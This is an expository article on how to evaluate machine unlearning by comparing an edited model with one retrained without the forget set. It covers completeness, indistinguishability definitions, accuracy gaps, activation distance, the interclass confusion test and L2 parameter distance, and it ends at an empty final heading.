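# Measuring how completely a model has forgotten by its distance to a retrained model

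## What unlearning is supposed to reproduce

Machine unlearning methods edit a trained model to resemble one that was never trained on certain data. Much of the early demand came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but a model can retain traces of that data after the company has deleted it from its databases. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan et al., 2019) reproduces an email that one of its authors received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. By then, thousands of classifiers had been trained on data that included those records.

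A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training starts them at random values and then improves them with the help of a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a classifier the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

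$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step, usually passing through the whole dataset several times.

Unlearning divides the training set $D$ into the forget set $D_f$, which holds the examples whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set $D_r$, which holds everything else. The original model is trained on all of $D$. The retrained model is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. The unlearned model is the original model after an unlearning method has edited it. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), gives the standard aim of making the unlearned model the same as the retrained one.

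### Why retraining is the reference, and why nobody wants to do it

The only reason to use the retrained model as the reference is that the forget set could not have influenced it. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call retraining the undisputed baseline. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, say that retraining gives the data's owner a kind of certificate, since the new model was never trained on the data.

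Checking that the model now gets the forget examples wrong is a poor test of unlearning, because a model retrained without them can still get most of them right. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) show this in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They removed a hundred images of one class and retrained. The retrained network misclassified 15.3% of the removed images on a set of celebrity faces, and 19.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It had learned enough from other pictures of the same person or kind of object. A model that got all hundred wrong would behave unlike any retrained model, and an attacker could use that difference to identify the removed images. When Golatkar and colleagues removed a whole class, the retrained network misclassified all of it. How many forget examples a model should get wrong depends on what else is in the data, and retraining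 measures this directly.

Retraining is also slow. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), the paper that coined the term, Cao and Yang reported that retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without a polluted sample took 26 hours, while their unlearning method took under a second. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Yu, He and colleagues consider even revisiting a small fraction of the retain set prohibitive for large language models.

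Some models can easily be made to match the retrained model without full retraining. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by looking at the closest ones, so deleting the stored examples gives exactly the retrained model, as Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) note in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* Naive Bayes, the method Zozzle uses, needs only counts from its training data, so Cao and Yang subtract the deleted example from the counts and recompute.

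Subtracting an example's own updates from a trained neural network does not remove all of the example's influence, because the example shifts the weights at one step and SGD computes every later gradient at the shifted weights. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, write this as a recursion in which each new step transforms the difference left by earlier steps. Bourtoule and colleagues avoid the problem by training separate models on separate shards of the data and retraining only the affected one. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points. These limitations make approximate methods appealing, which edit the finished weights to try to get close to the retrained model.

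### From completeness to equal distributions

Cao and Yang also gave the first account of how to judge the result. They called it completeness: how consistent the unlearned system is with one retrained from scratch. To measure it they ran both systems on a representative test set and counted how often the predictions matched,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f_u(x_i) = f_r(x_i)\big]$$

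where $f_u$ and $f_r$ are the unlearned and retrained systems, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the test inputs, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Correctness does not come into it; a mistake that both systems make still counts as agreement. Three of their four test systems scored 100%, and a spam filter for social networks scored 99.4%. The idea extends beyond predictions. Forgetting completeness is how closely the unlearned model agrees with the retrained model, and one can look for that agreement in the weights as well.

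Cao and Yang acknowledge a weakness in their definition. A randomised training algorithm can produce different models from the same data, so there is no single retrained system to match. They therefore require the unlearned system to match only one of the possible retrained systems. This hardly matters for naive Bayes but matters a good deal for neural networks, because an unlearning method would pass even if it always produced a model that retraining yields once in a million runs.

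Ginart and colleagues closed this hole by comparing procedures. Write $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. Their condition, which they state for a single deleted point, extends to a forget set as

$$U(A(D), D_f, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D_r)$$

The sign means "equal in distribution". If one trained and unlearned many times with fresh randomness, and separately retrained many times, every kind of model would appear equally often in both collections. This is the exact form of indistinguishability, and Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning the same way. They note that two models trained on the same data can differ, and that two models trained on different data can be identical. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model is therefore fairly weak evidence about the two procedures, because each model is a single draw from its distribution. But Thudi and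 colleagues point out that comparing whole distributions requires running the training algorithm many times, so in practice most researchers compare individual models.

### Equal weights or equal behaviour

"The same distribution of models" is still ambiguous, as Thudi and colleagues noticed, because a model can mean two things. It can mean a particular list of weights, or it can mean the function those weights compute, the map from inputs to outputs. So they give two definitions of exact unlearning. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the distribution of unlearned models and $\mathcal{H}_{D_r}$ for the distribution of retrained ones, these are

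$$\text{Def 1: } d_w(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H}_{D_r}) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Def 2: } d_{out}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H}_{D_r}) = 0$$

where $d_w$ measures the difference between distributions of weights and $d_{out}$ the difference between distributions of input-output maps.

Def 1 is the stronger of the two. For a fixed architecture, the weights determine the outputs, so equal distributions of weights guarantee equal distributions of outputs. Golatkar and colleagues prove a more general version. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero exactly when two distributions are identical. They show that no function an attacker computes from the weights can have a larger divergence than the weights themselves, so matching the weight distributions protects against any probe. However, equal distributions of outputs do not guarantee equal distributions of weights.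 One of their baselines, called hiding, deletes a class's row from the network's last layer. The model can never again output that class, but its earlier layers are unchanged.

The choice of definition depends largely on who can see which parts of the system. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) makes a related distinction between an algorithm's whole internal state and the part it publishes. Requiring only the published part to be indistinguishable from the result of retraining allows more efficient algorithms, but the operator may then keep a secret state that still depends on the deleted data, and users have to trust that it stays secret. Yu and colleagues define "retrain equivalence" in terms of outputs, requiring the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set to fall below some tolerance.

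### Nearly indistinguishable

Exact equality is too much to ask of most neural networks, so the field borrowed a relaxation from differential privacy, a framework that limits how far any one person's record can change an algorithm's output. An unlearning algorithm satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] + \delta$$

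$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta$$

This means no outcome can be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11, so the two probabilities can differ by roughly 11%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one can be 2.7 times the other. The small term $\delta$ bounds the chance that the $\varepsilon$ limit fails. When both are zero, the two probabilities must be equal.

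If the unlearned weights lie close to the retrained ones, that is good evidence that the edit did roughly what retraining would have done, but closeness alone does not guarantee privacy. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a linear regression in which each training example has one non-zero feature, shared with no other example, and all the weights start at zero. Weight $i$ ends up non-zero only if example $i$ was in the data. If an approximate method shrinks that weight to, say, 0.001, the result is within 0.001 of the retrained model, yet anyone who reads the weights can still tell that the example was there. Methods with an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee typically add random noise to mask such traces.

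Versions of the definition use different references. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) adopts one in which the retrained model also goes through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty deletion request, so any noise the algorithm adds affects both models. This is convenient for proofs, but it also means that an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same useless model satisfies the definition perfectly, so this kind of guarantee needs a separate check on accuracy.

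*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that indistinguishability is a stricter privacy standard than some settings need, because it guards against the most knowledgeable attacker imaginable. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that it is too weak for a company that keeps releasing updated models, because internal records can keep leaking deleted data across releases. Neither criticism bears much on the narrower question of how close an edited model is to a retrained one.

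Brimhall and colleagues framed indistinguishability as a game in which an attacker, with access to either the weights or only the outputs, tries to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. In their early tests of four published methods on a mid-sized image network, the attacker could tell the two apart for every method.

### Two simple methods

Two methods are common baselines in this literature. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, which is meant to make the model forget what it learned only from the forget set. Gradient ascent, or NegGrad, reverses the sign of the SGD update on the forget set, so each step raises the loss on those examples.

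Gradient ascent may be unable to reach the reference at all. Yu and colleagues studied linear regression models that had learned the same datasets in different orders, then applied identical gradient ascent to each. The gap between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the models cannot all stay near one retrained target. In language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training order also affected the results within a few steps. In the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of the responses to be forgotten fell by 7.9 when the forget set had come first in training and by only 0.18 when it had come last. These experiments compare unlearned models with one another, so they do not show which order ends up closest to a retrained model. Still, a method that uses only the forget set cannot correct for training order, because it has no information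 about that order.

### Untraining and unlearning

This all assumes that the goal is to undo training on particular examples. Much recent work also called unlearning has a different goal, such as removing a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon or its ability to copy an artist's style. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate words for the two goals. Untraining removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or concept those examples represent, including what the model learned from similar examples outside the forget set.

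They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, from which someone wants two circles and a star removed. Many other circles remain, so a model retrained without the three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, and a model that has untrained them should too. The retrained model misclassifies the star because few other stars are left. Someone who wanted the model to forget circles and stars altogether would consider this result a failure. If the model never memorised the forget examples, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, which does nothing to remove the concepts.

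Distance to a retrained model measures untraining. It can also measure whether an unwanted behaviour has been removed, but only if the retrained model was trained on no examples of that behaviour, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice one may not be able to list them all. A model very close to its retrained counterpart may therefore still retain everything its owner wanted removed, because the same things can be learned from the retain set.

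## Why equal accuracy does not show equal models

Most unlearning papers start their evaluation with accuracy, the share of examples a model labels correctly. Forget accuracy is that share on the forget set, retain accuracy is the share on the retain set, and test accuracy is the share on held-out examples that the model never trained on. The accuracy gap is the difference between the unlearned model's score and the retrained model's. For a set $S$ of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$,

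$$\text{acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_S = \big|\text{acc}_S(f_u) - \text{acc}_S(f_r)\big|$$

where $f_u$ and $f_r$ are again the unlearned and retrained models. Cao and Yang's completeness compares the two models' answers with each other, input by input. The accuracy gap compares each model with the correct labels and then subtracts the totals, which is a much looser check.

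### The target is the retrained model's score, not zero

Golatkar and colleagues found that a retrained model can still get most of the forget set right, so the target for forget accuracy is the retrained model's score. Some evaluations instead treat lower forget accuracy as better. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes an effective method as one that substantially reduces forget accuracy while keeping retain accuracy high. That is reasonable when the forget set is a whole class, as in *PURGE* (2026), where the retrained model scores 0% on it.

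When the deleted images are chosen at random, by contrast, the retrained model should classify them about as accurately as test images, because it has seen neither. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed 5,000 random images from a CIFAR-10 training set of 40,000. The original model classified all 5,000 correctly. The retrained model got 86.32% of them right, almost the same as its test accuracy of 85.91%.

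Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found the same thing in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their retrained models answered 77–85% of the forget questions correctly, because some of the answers can be inferred from the retained data. One of their methods, Random Labels, trains the model on wrong answers to the forget questions. Random Labels had the lowest forget accuracy on their main model at every learning rate, and at the highest rate it was also farthest from the retrained model's forget and retain accuracies.

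### What the percentage leaves out

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and its accuracy is the fraction of examples for which the most probable label is correct. Using only the top label discards the model's confidence, and averaging over examples discards which ones it got wrong. Accuracy also doesn't reflect anything inside the network that leaves the top label unchanged.

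Suppose the forget set is 50 photographs of cats and dogs, and both models get 38 right.

| Photographs | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | wrong | right | no |
| 13–24 | right | wrong | no |
| 25–50 | right | right | yes |

Both models score 76%, so the accuracy gap is zero. But they disagree on 24 of the 50 photographs, so completeness is 26/50, or 52%. Tossing a coin for each photograph would give about the same completeness, since there are only two labels. If the two models had made the same 12 mistakes, completeness would have been 100% and the accuracy gap would still have been zero.

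Real networks usually fall between these extremes. Disagreement between two models with the same error rate can range from zero to twice that rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random starting weights or a different batch order. The pairs disagreed about as often as each network erred, or slightly less, which at 24% error is roughly 9 to 12 photographs in 50. Even two retrained models would disagree on some inputs, so some disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one is normal.

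Accuracy does not show which examples a model gets wrong, and this can matter a great deal. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two simple networks and a population containing a rare group. One network classifies everybody correctly, while the other misclassifies every member of the rare group. If the group is 1% of the population, the networks' accuracies differ by only one point. Their weights can also be arbitrarily close, so a small parameter distance does not show that two models behave alike either.

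A model's confidence can reveal that it was trained on an example even when its accuracy suggests the example was forgotten. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, tested this with membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer whether it was trained on a given example. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the popular method SalUn had an accuracy of 74.9% on the examples to be forgotten, against 69.5% for the retrained model. The attack still distinguished the SalUn model from the retrained one with a score of 89.45, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their own method had an accuracy of 95.6% on the same examples, which looks like a failure to forget, but the attack scored only 55.1 against it.

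Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their best variant cut the forget gap from 2.70 points to 0.56, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' probabilities on the forget set fell only from 0.443 to 0.395.

### How much of a gap is noise

Many forget sets are small. With 50 forgotten examples, each one is worth 2 percentage points. If those examples are a random draw from the kind of data one might be asked to delete, the standard error of the error rate $p$ on $n$ examples is

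$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 points at 24% error. A rough 95% interval runs from 12% to 36%. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take about 1,800 examples.

The uncertainty in the accuracy gap depends on how often the two models disagree. If two equally accurate models disagree on 12 of the 50 examples, the gap's standard error is about 7 points. If they disagree on 24, as in the table, it is about 10. With that much uncertainty, a measured gap of 6 points or of zero is only weak evidence about whether the models differ.

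The formula also fails near 0% and 100% accuracy. If a model gets all 50 examples right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, suggest Wilson intervals for such cases. For 50 correct out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100%.

Larger forget sets do not remove the variation between training runs. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the batch order. Researchers often train one original model and then run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. Lanyon and colleagues show why this is not enough. With $I$ training seeds and $J$ unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average score is

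$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to training and to unlearning. Increasing $J$ leaves the training term untouched. They trained 75 original models for each setting and found that this term was often the larger one. For Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method with no randomness of its own, it averaged about 455 squared points when they deleted whole classes, a standard deviation of around 21 points. For Random Labels it was practically zero, so no single number of seeds suits every method.

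When the forget set is small and results vary between seeds, accuracy comparisons can be close to useless. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 0.1% of a face recogniser's training images, at most 18 photographs. Over ten seeds, the unlearning method Random Labels left forget accuracy an average of 49 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

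### Closer in accuracy, farther in activations

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models with matching accuracies are otherwise the same. They used three vision-language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions about images, MMBench and ScienceQA. For each combination of model and question set, they fine-tuned an original model on 1,000 questions and a retrained model on the 900 left after removing a 100-question forget set. They then applied six unlearning methods, each at three learning rates, to the original models from five of the six combinations. They used three seeds for most of these combinations, producing 234 unlearned models in total.

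They first checked whether the accuracies were meaningful, and several were not. MMBench repeats its questions with the answer options reordered, so a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. Under a lenient scoring rule that some pipelines use, an untrained model scored 87% against the correct letters and 84% against wrong ones. They removed the duplicates and used a stricter scorer. They also left out the sixth combination because its original model had not memorised the forget questions well enough.

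They call an unlearned model healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70, and 170 of the 234 were. For each of these they asked whether it was closer to the retrained model than the original model had been before any unlearning, and they measured closeness in two ways. One was the sum of the forget and retain accuracy gaps. The other was activation distance,

$$\text{AD}(f_u, f_r) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f}\big\lVert a_u(x) - a_r(x)\big\rVert_2$$

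where $a(x)$ is the list of numbers that comes out of the language model's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the positions in the prompt, and the double bars mean the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists.

Of the 170 healthy models, 132 (78%) had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 (94%) had moved farther away in activation distance, so at least 121 did both. The median model's activation distance was 13–31% larger than the original model's, depending on the setting, and none of the 11 models that moved closer by this measure did so by more than 2.2%. Setting the cut-off for "healthy" anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80 changed these percentages by only a few points.

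The result has some weaknesses. The 170 models share questions, methods and starting points, so they are far from 170 independent trials. Activation distance also tends to grow with the size of an edit, whatever its direction. Khan and colleagues trained only one retrained model per setting, with the same seed as the original, so they did not measure how far apart two retrained models with different seeds would be. The shared seed may also have made the original look unusually close to the retrained model.

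Their other checks do not depend on activations. Among the healthy models, those with lower forget accuracy gave the retrained model's answer less often on test questions that neither had trained on. The researchers also trained models on several orderings of the answer options, unlearned, and then reordered the options again. Of the ScienceQA forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. So at least on ScienceQA, unlearning lowered accuracy partly by suppressing an answer in one format.

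### Planting something to forget

Accuracy is a particularly weak test when the deleted examples are chosen at random, because the retain set still contains many similar examples. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10. Their retrained model scored 94.32% on both the forgotten images and the test set. A model that had forgotten nothing and classified every forgotten image correctly would score only 5.68 points higher than the retrained model on those images.

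Goel and colleagues had proposed a way round this in 2022, the Interclass Confusion test. It starts before the original model exists:

1. Pick two classes, such as cats and dogs, and take an equal number of training images from each.
2. Swap their labels, so that these cats are labelled dogs and these dogs are labelled cats.
3. Train the original model on the whole dataset, wrong labels included.
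4. Make the mislabelled images the forget set and run the unlearning method.
5. Count how many cats the model still calls dogs, and how many dogs it calls cats.

The retained images are correctly labelled, so training on them alone should not make a model especially likely to confuse the two classes. Counting cat-dog confusions on the swapped images shows whether the model still remembers the wrong labels, while counting them on unseen test images shows whether the confusion has spread to other cats and dogs.

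Goel and colleagues swapped 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and trained a network with 110 layers. They then tried to unlearn by fine-tuning only its last 10 or last 50 layers on the retain set:

| Model | Swapped images confused (of 4,000) | Test cats and dogs confused (of 2,000) | Error on full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 16.00% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 | 335 | 10.24% |
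| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 | 229 | 9.25% |
| Retrained | 390 | 184 | 9.33% |

Fine-tuning 50 layers brought test error to within a tenth of a point of the retrained model's, but the fine-tuned model still confused 179 more of the swapped images than the retrained model did. Fine-tuning 10 layers brought test error to within a point of the retrained model's, but left more than three times as many images confused.

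Retraining just the last layer from scratch looked like complete forgetting when the forget set was a whole class, but the confusion test showed that the earlier layers still held a good deal of information about the deleted images. With random deletions, the measurements barely differed between retraining one layer and retraining ten.

The test requires somebody to corrupt the training data in advance, so it can assess an unlearning method but not a model already in use. Goel and colleagues also say that passing it does not prove complete unlearning, and they leave open what the passing score should be. Researchers still use it, for example in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

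### Why evaluations still report accuracy gaps

Accuracy gaps remain a standard measure in 2026. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports retain, forget and test accuracy and a membership inference score after 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images are deleted. Khosrowshahli and colleagues rank methods by the average gap across the same four measures. Vahedifar and colleagues call forget accuracy a "poor proxy" for forgetting but still report its gap to the retrained model.

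Comparing accuracy is practical. Once a retrained model exists, computing the accuracy gaps requires only predictions and correct labels, not access to the weights. It also works when the two models have different architectures.

A large gap in accuracy is also evidence of failure. Two models that give the same answers have the same accuracy on every set of examples, so a gap well outside the spread among retrained models rules out a match. Andreou and colleagues deleted all the photographs of one person at a time from their face recogniser. One method they used was UNSIR, which damages the model's ability to recognise a class and then repairs its performance on the other classes. After unlearning with UNSIR, accuracy on new photographs of the deleted person was still 89 points above the retrained model's. Their membership inference test did not detect this, because its scores were within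 0.05 of the retrained model's for every method they tried.

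## How L2 parameter distance is computed and what it implies

Accuracy and completeness look only at a model's answers. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's compares the models themselves. Write $w_o$, $w_u$ and $w_r$ for the weights of the original, unlearned and retrained models. The parameter distance between the last two is the L2 norm, or ordinary straight-line length, of their difference:

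$$\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(w_{u,i} - w_{r,i}\big)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. It is zero only when every weight matches.

Unlearning starts from the original model, so the same quantity also measures the error in the edit. The exact parameter change, $\Delta = w_r - w_o$, is what a perfect edit would add to the original weights. The approximate parameter change, $a = w_u - w_o$, is what the method actually adds. The original weights cancel:

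$$\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2 = \lVert (w_o + a) - (w_o + \Delta)\rVert_2 = \lVert \Delta - a\rVert_2$$

If a model has two weights, with the original at (1.0, 2.0) and the retrained model at (1.3, 1.6), the exact change is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5.

| Edit | Approximate change | Its length | Distance to retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partly right | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
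| Right length, wrong direction | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The first row gives the unedited distance, which is how far the original model is from the retrained one. In the last row, the edit has exactly the right length but still increases the distance. This happens whenever an edit of the right length points more than 60 degrees away from the exact change. In a network with millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the exact change, so a random edit nearly always increases the distance.

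Qiao and colleagues plot the length of the approximate change against the length of the exact change for a small image network, varying which examples they delete. Their own method's lengths stay close to the exact ones, while those of two older methods match for some deletions and are far off for others. A difference in length proves that the approximate change is wrong by at least that difference, but matching lengths do not prove that the distance between the two changes is small.

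### Running the measurement

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the initial weights and the batch order, and train the original model on all the data.
2. Go back to the same initial weights and run through the same batches in the same order, leaving out only the forget set. This gives the retrained model.
3. Run the unlearning method on the original model.
4. Copy each model's weights into one long list, in the same order for both models.
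5. Subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

Step 2 is paired retraining, which matters because two unpaired runs can end at different weights even on identical data. An unlearning method starts from one trained model and has no information about where a run with other random choices would have ended. Pairing the runs removes those choices from the comparison, so the exact parameter change reflects the forget set.

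Even with pairing, researchers must choose what to divide the summed gradient by when a batch has lost some examples. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) divides by the number of examples left and skips the step if none are left. Qiao and colleagues keep dividing by the original batch size, so each remaining example contributes as much as it did before. If a batch of 64 loses 19 examples, each of the other 45 contributes 1.42 times as much under the first rule as under the second. Two researchers with the same original model and forget set could therefore measure distance to different retrained models.

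Reusing the random seed does not fully pair the retrained model with the original. In their face recognition experiments, Andreou and colleagues retrain with the original run's seed, which reproduces its initial weights, but they load the retain set as a new, shorter dataset. Shuffling a shorter list with the same seed normally gives a different order, so their distances probably reflect differences in batch order as well as the deletion.

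Even perfect pairing would leave some noise, because computers round their arithmetic and the rounding can differ from run to run. Thudi and colleagues note that training twice on the same data, in the same order and from the same initial weights, can produce different final weights. The distance between two runs of the paired retraining shows how large this effect is, and it would be unreasonable to expect an unlearning method to get closer to the retrained model than that.

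### Reading the number

The raw distance tends to grow with the number of weights, so it is hard to compare across models. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the root mean square (RMS) difference per weight:

$$\text{RMS} = \frac{\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Qiao and colleagues measured a distance of 2.21 between a fine-tuned and a retrained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights. This is a root-mean-square (RMS) difference of about 0.0007 per weight. Andreou and colleagues used the Random Labels method to delete one person at a time from two face recognisers. The average distance to the retrained model was 32.0 for a ResNet-18 and 36.9 for a Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer's distance is slightly larger, but its RMS difference is less than half the ResNet-18's (0.0040 against 0.0096) because it has about 86 million weights.

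The RMS difference is an average, and it hides where the differences are. A distance of 2.21 could mean that every weight is off by 0.0007, or that one weight is off by 2.21 and the rest are perfect. Breaking the distance down by layer helps. With $w^{(l)}$ for the weights in layer $l$, the squared layer distances add up to the squared total:

$$\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{l}\big\lVert w_u^{(l)} - w_r^{(l)}\big\rVert_2^2$$

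Golatkar and colleagues' hiding baseline, for example, edits only the last layer. Every earlier layer would be exactly as far from the retrained model as it was before the edit, which is obvious layer by layer and easy to miss in the total. (The name "layer-wise distance" can mislead here. Andreou and colleagues use it for a formula that sums over all layers, which is just the whole-model distance.)

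The most useful normalisation is the ratio to the unedited distance:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2}{\lVert w_o - w_r\rVert_2}$$

A perfect edit scores 0, no edit scores 1, and an edit that moves the model away from the retrained one scores above 1. This matters because deleting a small part of the data may barely change the weights in the first place. The average of $n$ numbers is a simple case. Deleting $r$ of them gives

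$$\text{mean of all} - \text{mean of retained} = \frac{r}{n}\,\big(\text{mean of deleted} - \text{mean of retained}\big)$$

Wu and colleagues use the sample mean to explain why they expect the distance between the unedited and retrained models to be of order $r/n$, the fraction of the data deleted. If someone deletes 0.1% of the data, a method that does nothing may therefore leave the model very close to the retrained one.

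It can be hard to tell whether a method has achieved anything without knowing how far the original model was from the retrained model. The six methods that Andreou and colleagues used to delete people from the ResNet-18 all ended between 31.5 and 32.3 from the retrained model. They do not report the original model's distance, so one cannot tell from these numbers whether any of the six methods moved the model closer.

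### From replaying a training run to a standard metric

DeltaGrad is a method for retraining quickly by replaying the original run. During the original training it saves the weights and the gradient at every step. After a deletion it goes through the steps again, and at most of them it estimates the full-data gradient at the new weights $w'_t$ from the saved one:

$$\nabla F(w'_t) \approx \nabla F(w_t) + B_t\,(w'_t - w_t)$$

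Here $F$ is the average loss on the full dataset, and $B_t$ is a quickly computed estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. DeltaGrad then subtracts the deleted examples' own gradients, which are quick to compute because there are few of them. It computes exact gradients for the first few steps and at regular intervals afterwards to stop errors from building up. DeltaGrad was up to 6.5 times faster than ordinary retraining.

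Wu and colleagues judged DeltaGrad by its distance to the retrained weights, and for a logistic regression on a collection of news stories they plotted the unedited model's distance alongside it. They also proved that DeltaGrad's distance shrinks faster than the deleted fraction $r/n$ as that fraction goes to zero. If the unedited distance is of order $r/n$, the ratio of DeltaGrad's distance to the unedited distance also goes to zero. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Most neural networks don't have such a loss, but DeltaGrad also worked on the two-layer networks they tried.

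Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, worked with linear and logistic regression and defined the retrained weights as the minimum of the loss on the retained data. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so there is only one retrained model and pairing is unnecessary. For linear regression, they found a shortcut for calculating what the retrained model would predict on the deleted points without training it. Their method moves the original weights just far enough to give those predictions. With $x_1,\dots,x_k$ for the input features of the $k$ deleted points, the edit is

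$$a = \text{proj}_{\text{span}(x_1,\dots,x_k)}(\Delta)$$

This edit is the part of the exact parameter change that lies in the directions of the deleted inputs. No other edit built from those directions gets closer to the retrained weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, the edit cannot increase the distance to those weights. It may not reduce the distance by much, though, because $k$ deleted points span only $k$ of the $d$ directions, and Izzo and colleagues assume that $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

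They also used a feature injection test, which gives only the deleted points an artificial feature that perfectly predicts their labels. The original model learns to put weight on this feature, and the test measures how much of that weight the unlearning method removes. One leftover weight can reveal a lot about the deleted people while adding almost nothing to the total distance, much as in Guo and colleagues' linear regression example.

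Thudi and colleagues named this distance "verification error". They sorted the existing measures of unlearning into those that compare weights and those that compare outputs, and argued that researchers should try to reduce verification error because it implies many of the other measures. By 2026 it was a standard option in software for comparing unlearning methods. The toolkit by Andreou and colleagues uses it as the only measure of "parametric equivalence", alongside measures of behaviour, privacy, forgetting and efficiency. They add that a small distance does not legally verify that someone's data has been erased.

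### What closeness in weights implies for outputs

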